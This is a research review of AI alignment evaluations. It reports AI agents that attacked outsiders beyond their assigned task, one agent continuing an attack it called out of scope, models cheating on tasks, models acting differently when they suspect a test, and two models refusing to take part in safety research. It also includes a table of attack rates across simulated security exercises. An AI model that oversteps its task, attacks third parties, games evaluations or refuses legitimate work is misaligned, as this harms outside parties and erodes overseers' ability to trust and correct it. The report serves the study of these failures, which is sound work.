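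In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann quotes one agent that recognised the attack as "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and the other agents were doing it too.

### Saying "this is a test" and acting on it

The game-theoretic models of testing assume that a misaligned system behaves better when it thinks it is in a test. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in an exercise and attacked people anyway. This can be consistent with the assumption, because it matters what a system thinks the test is for. It has less reason to hold back if it believes that its targets are simulated, and more if it believes that someone is checking its conduct. A single figure for evaluation awareness that combines these beliefs is therefore hard to interpret.

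Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, several times each, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The results of the models' actions were fabricated, and the researchers separately checked whether the models said so in their written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Wrote that results were fabricated |
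|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a zero in the table, but their reasoning differed. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise.

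Researchers also can't easily tell how often a model recognises a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Either it had suspicions that it didn't write down, or the question gave it the idea. Models also suspect tests where there are none. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that in 0.76% of the company's internal use, a model's reasoning suggested that it thought it was in a simulation when it was doing real work.

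The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues found that this suspicion generally led models not to attack, so they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic thinks that more alignment exercises in training may explain part of the improvement, since adding them to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

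Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to make tests harder to recognise by giving an automated examiner the instructions, tools and code that developers use in real deployments. The average score for how well its test conversations passed for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that recognised both versions as tests would also behave the same way in both.

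Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about safety tests refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. If a model's training data includes descriptions of the tests, the model may behave better on them than it does elsewhere.

Neither experiment settles the question about the newer Claude models. To settle it, researchers would have to change only whether one of these models suspects an alignment test and see whether it attacks more often. Such suspicions can affect at least what a model says. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

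### What developers and reviewers conclude

The published conclusions range from claims about tests to claims about goals, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

The weakest claims, and the easiest to defend, are that models behaved well on tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Two Claude models often refused to take part in the research, which is inconvenient but not hidden. In its account of this work, UK AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent" and much harder to build than tests of skill.

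Test results can also support an upper limit on a failure rate. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in AISI's 300 runs, so the rule of three puts its rate below 1% for exercises of that kind. But the runs consisted of 100 exercises run three times each, and repeats may well have the same outcome, so 3% is a safer limit.

Such a limit doesn't carry over to other tests, even similar ones. In Anthropic's own simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, the figures for those two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the worst of the models they tested, so the comparison between models seems more dependable than any of the rates.

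Anthropic concludes that the misbehaviour in these incidents is "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Like the company's assessment of Claude Fable 5, this is a forecast with no numerical limit. Anthropic has some evidence for it. A search of about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work found no further incident as severe as the four, though an earlier, smaller search had missed one of them. But Anthropic was looking for cases where a model had reached the internet, and most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. A model can cause almost no incidents in millions of transcripts and still attack 80% of the time in situations that invite it.

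Anthropic also reports that it found no evidence of "goals beyond the assigned task", which is the closest it comes to a claim about goals. The finding makes a secret plan less likely, but it doesn't establish what the models care about, since several goals could have produced the same transcripts.

Anthropic writes in the assessment that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added one, which should catch this fault if it returns, but it expects that other gaps remain. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

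Großmann argues more broadly that developers can't verify alignment once and for all, because people's values, the tasks and the surroundings keep changing, and that safety therefore needs continuing work. The incidents support at least his point about surroundings. Anthropic's audits covered many situations, but not the one that a misconfigured network created.

Audits are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. The model usually wrote that its results were fabricated, so the test can't show how often it would attack real people. But the attacks were outside its assigned task whether or not the targets were real, and OpenAI could learn this before releasing the model.
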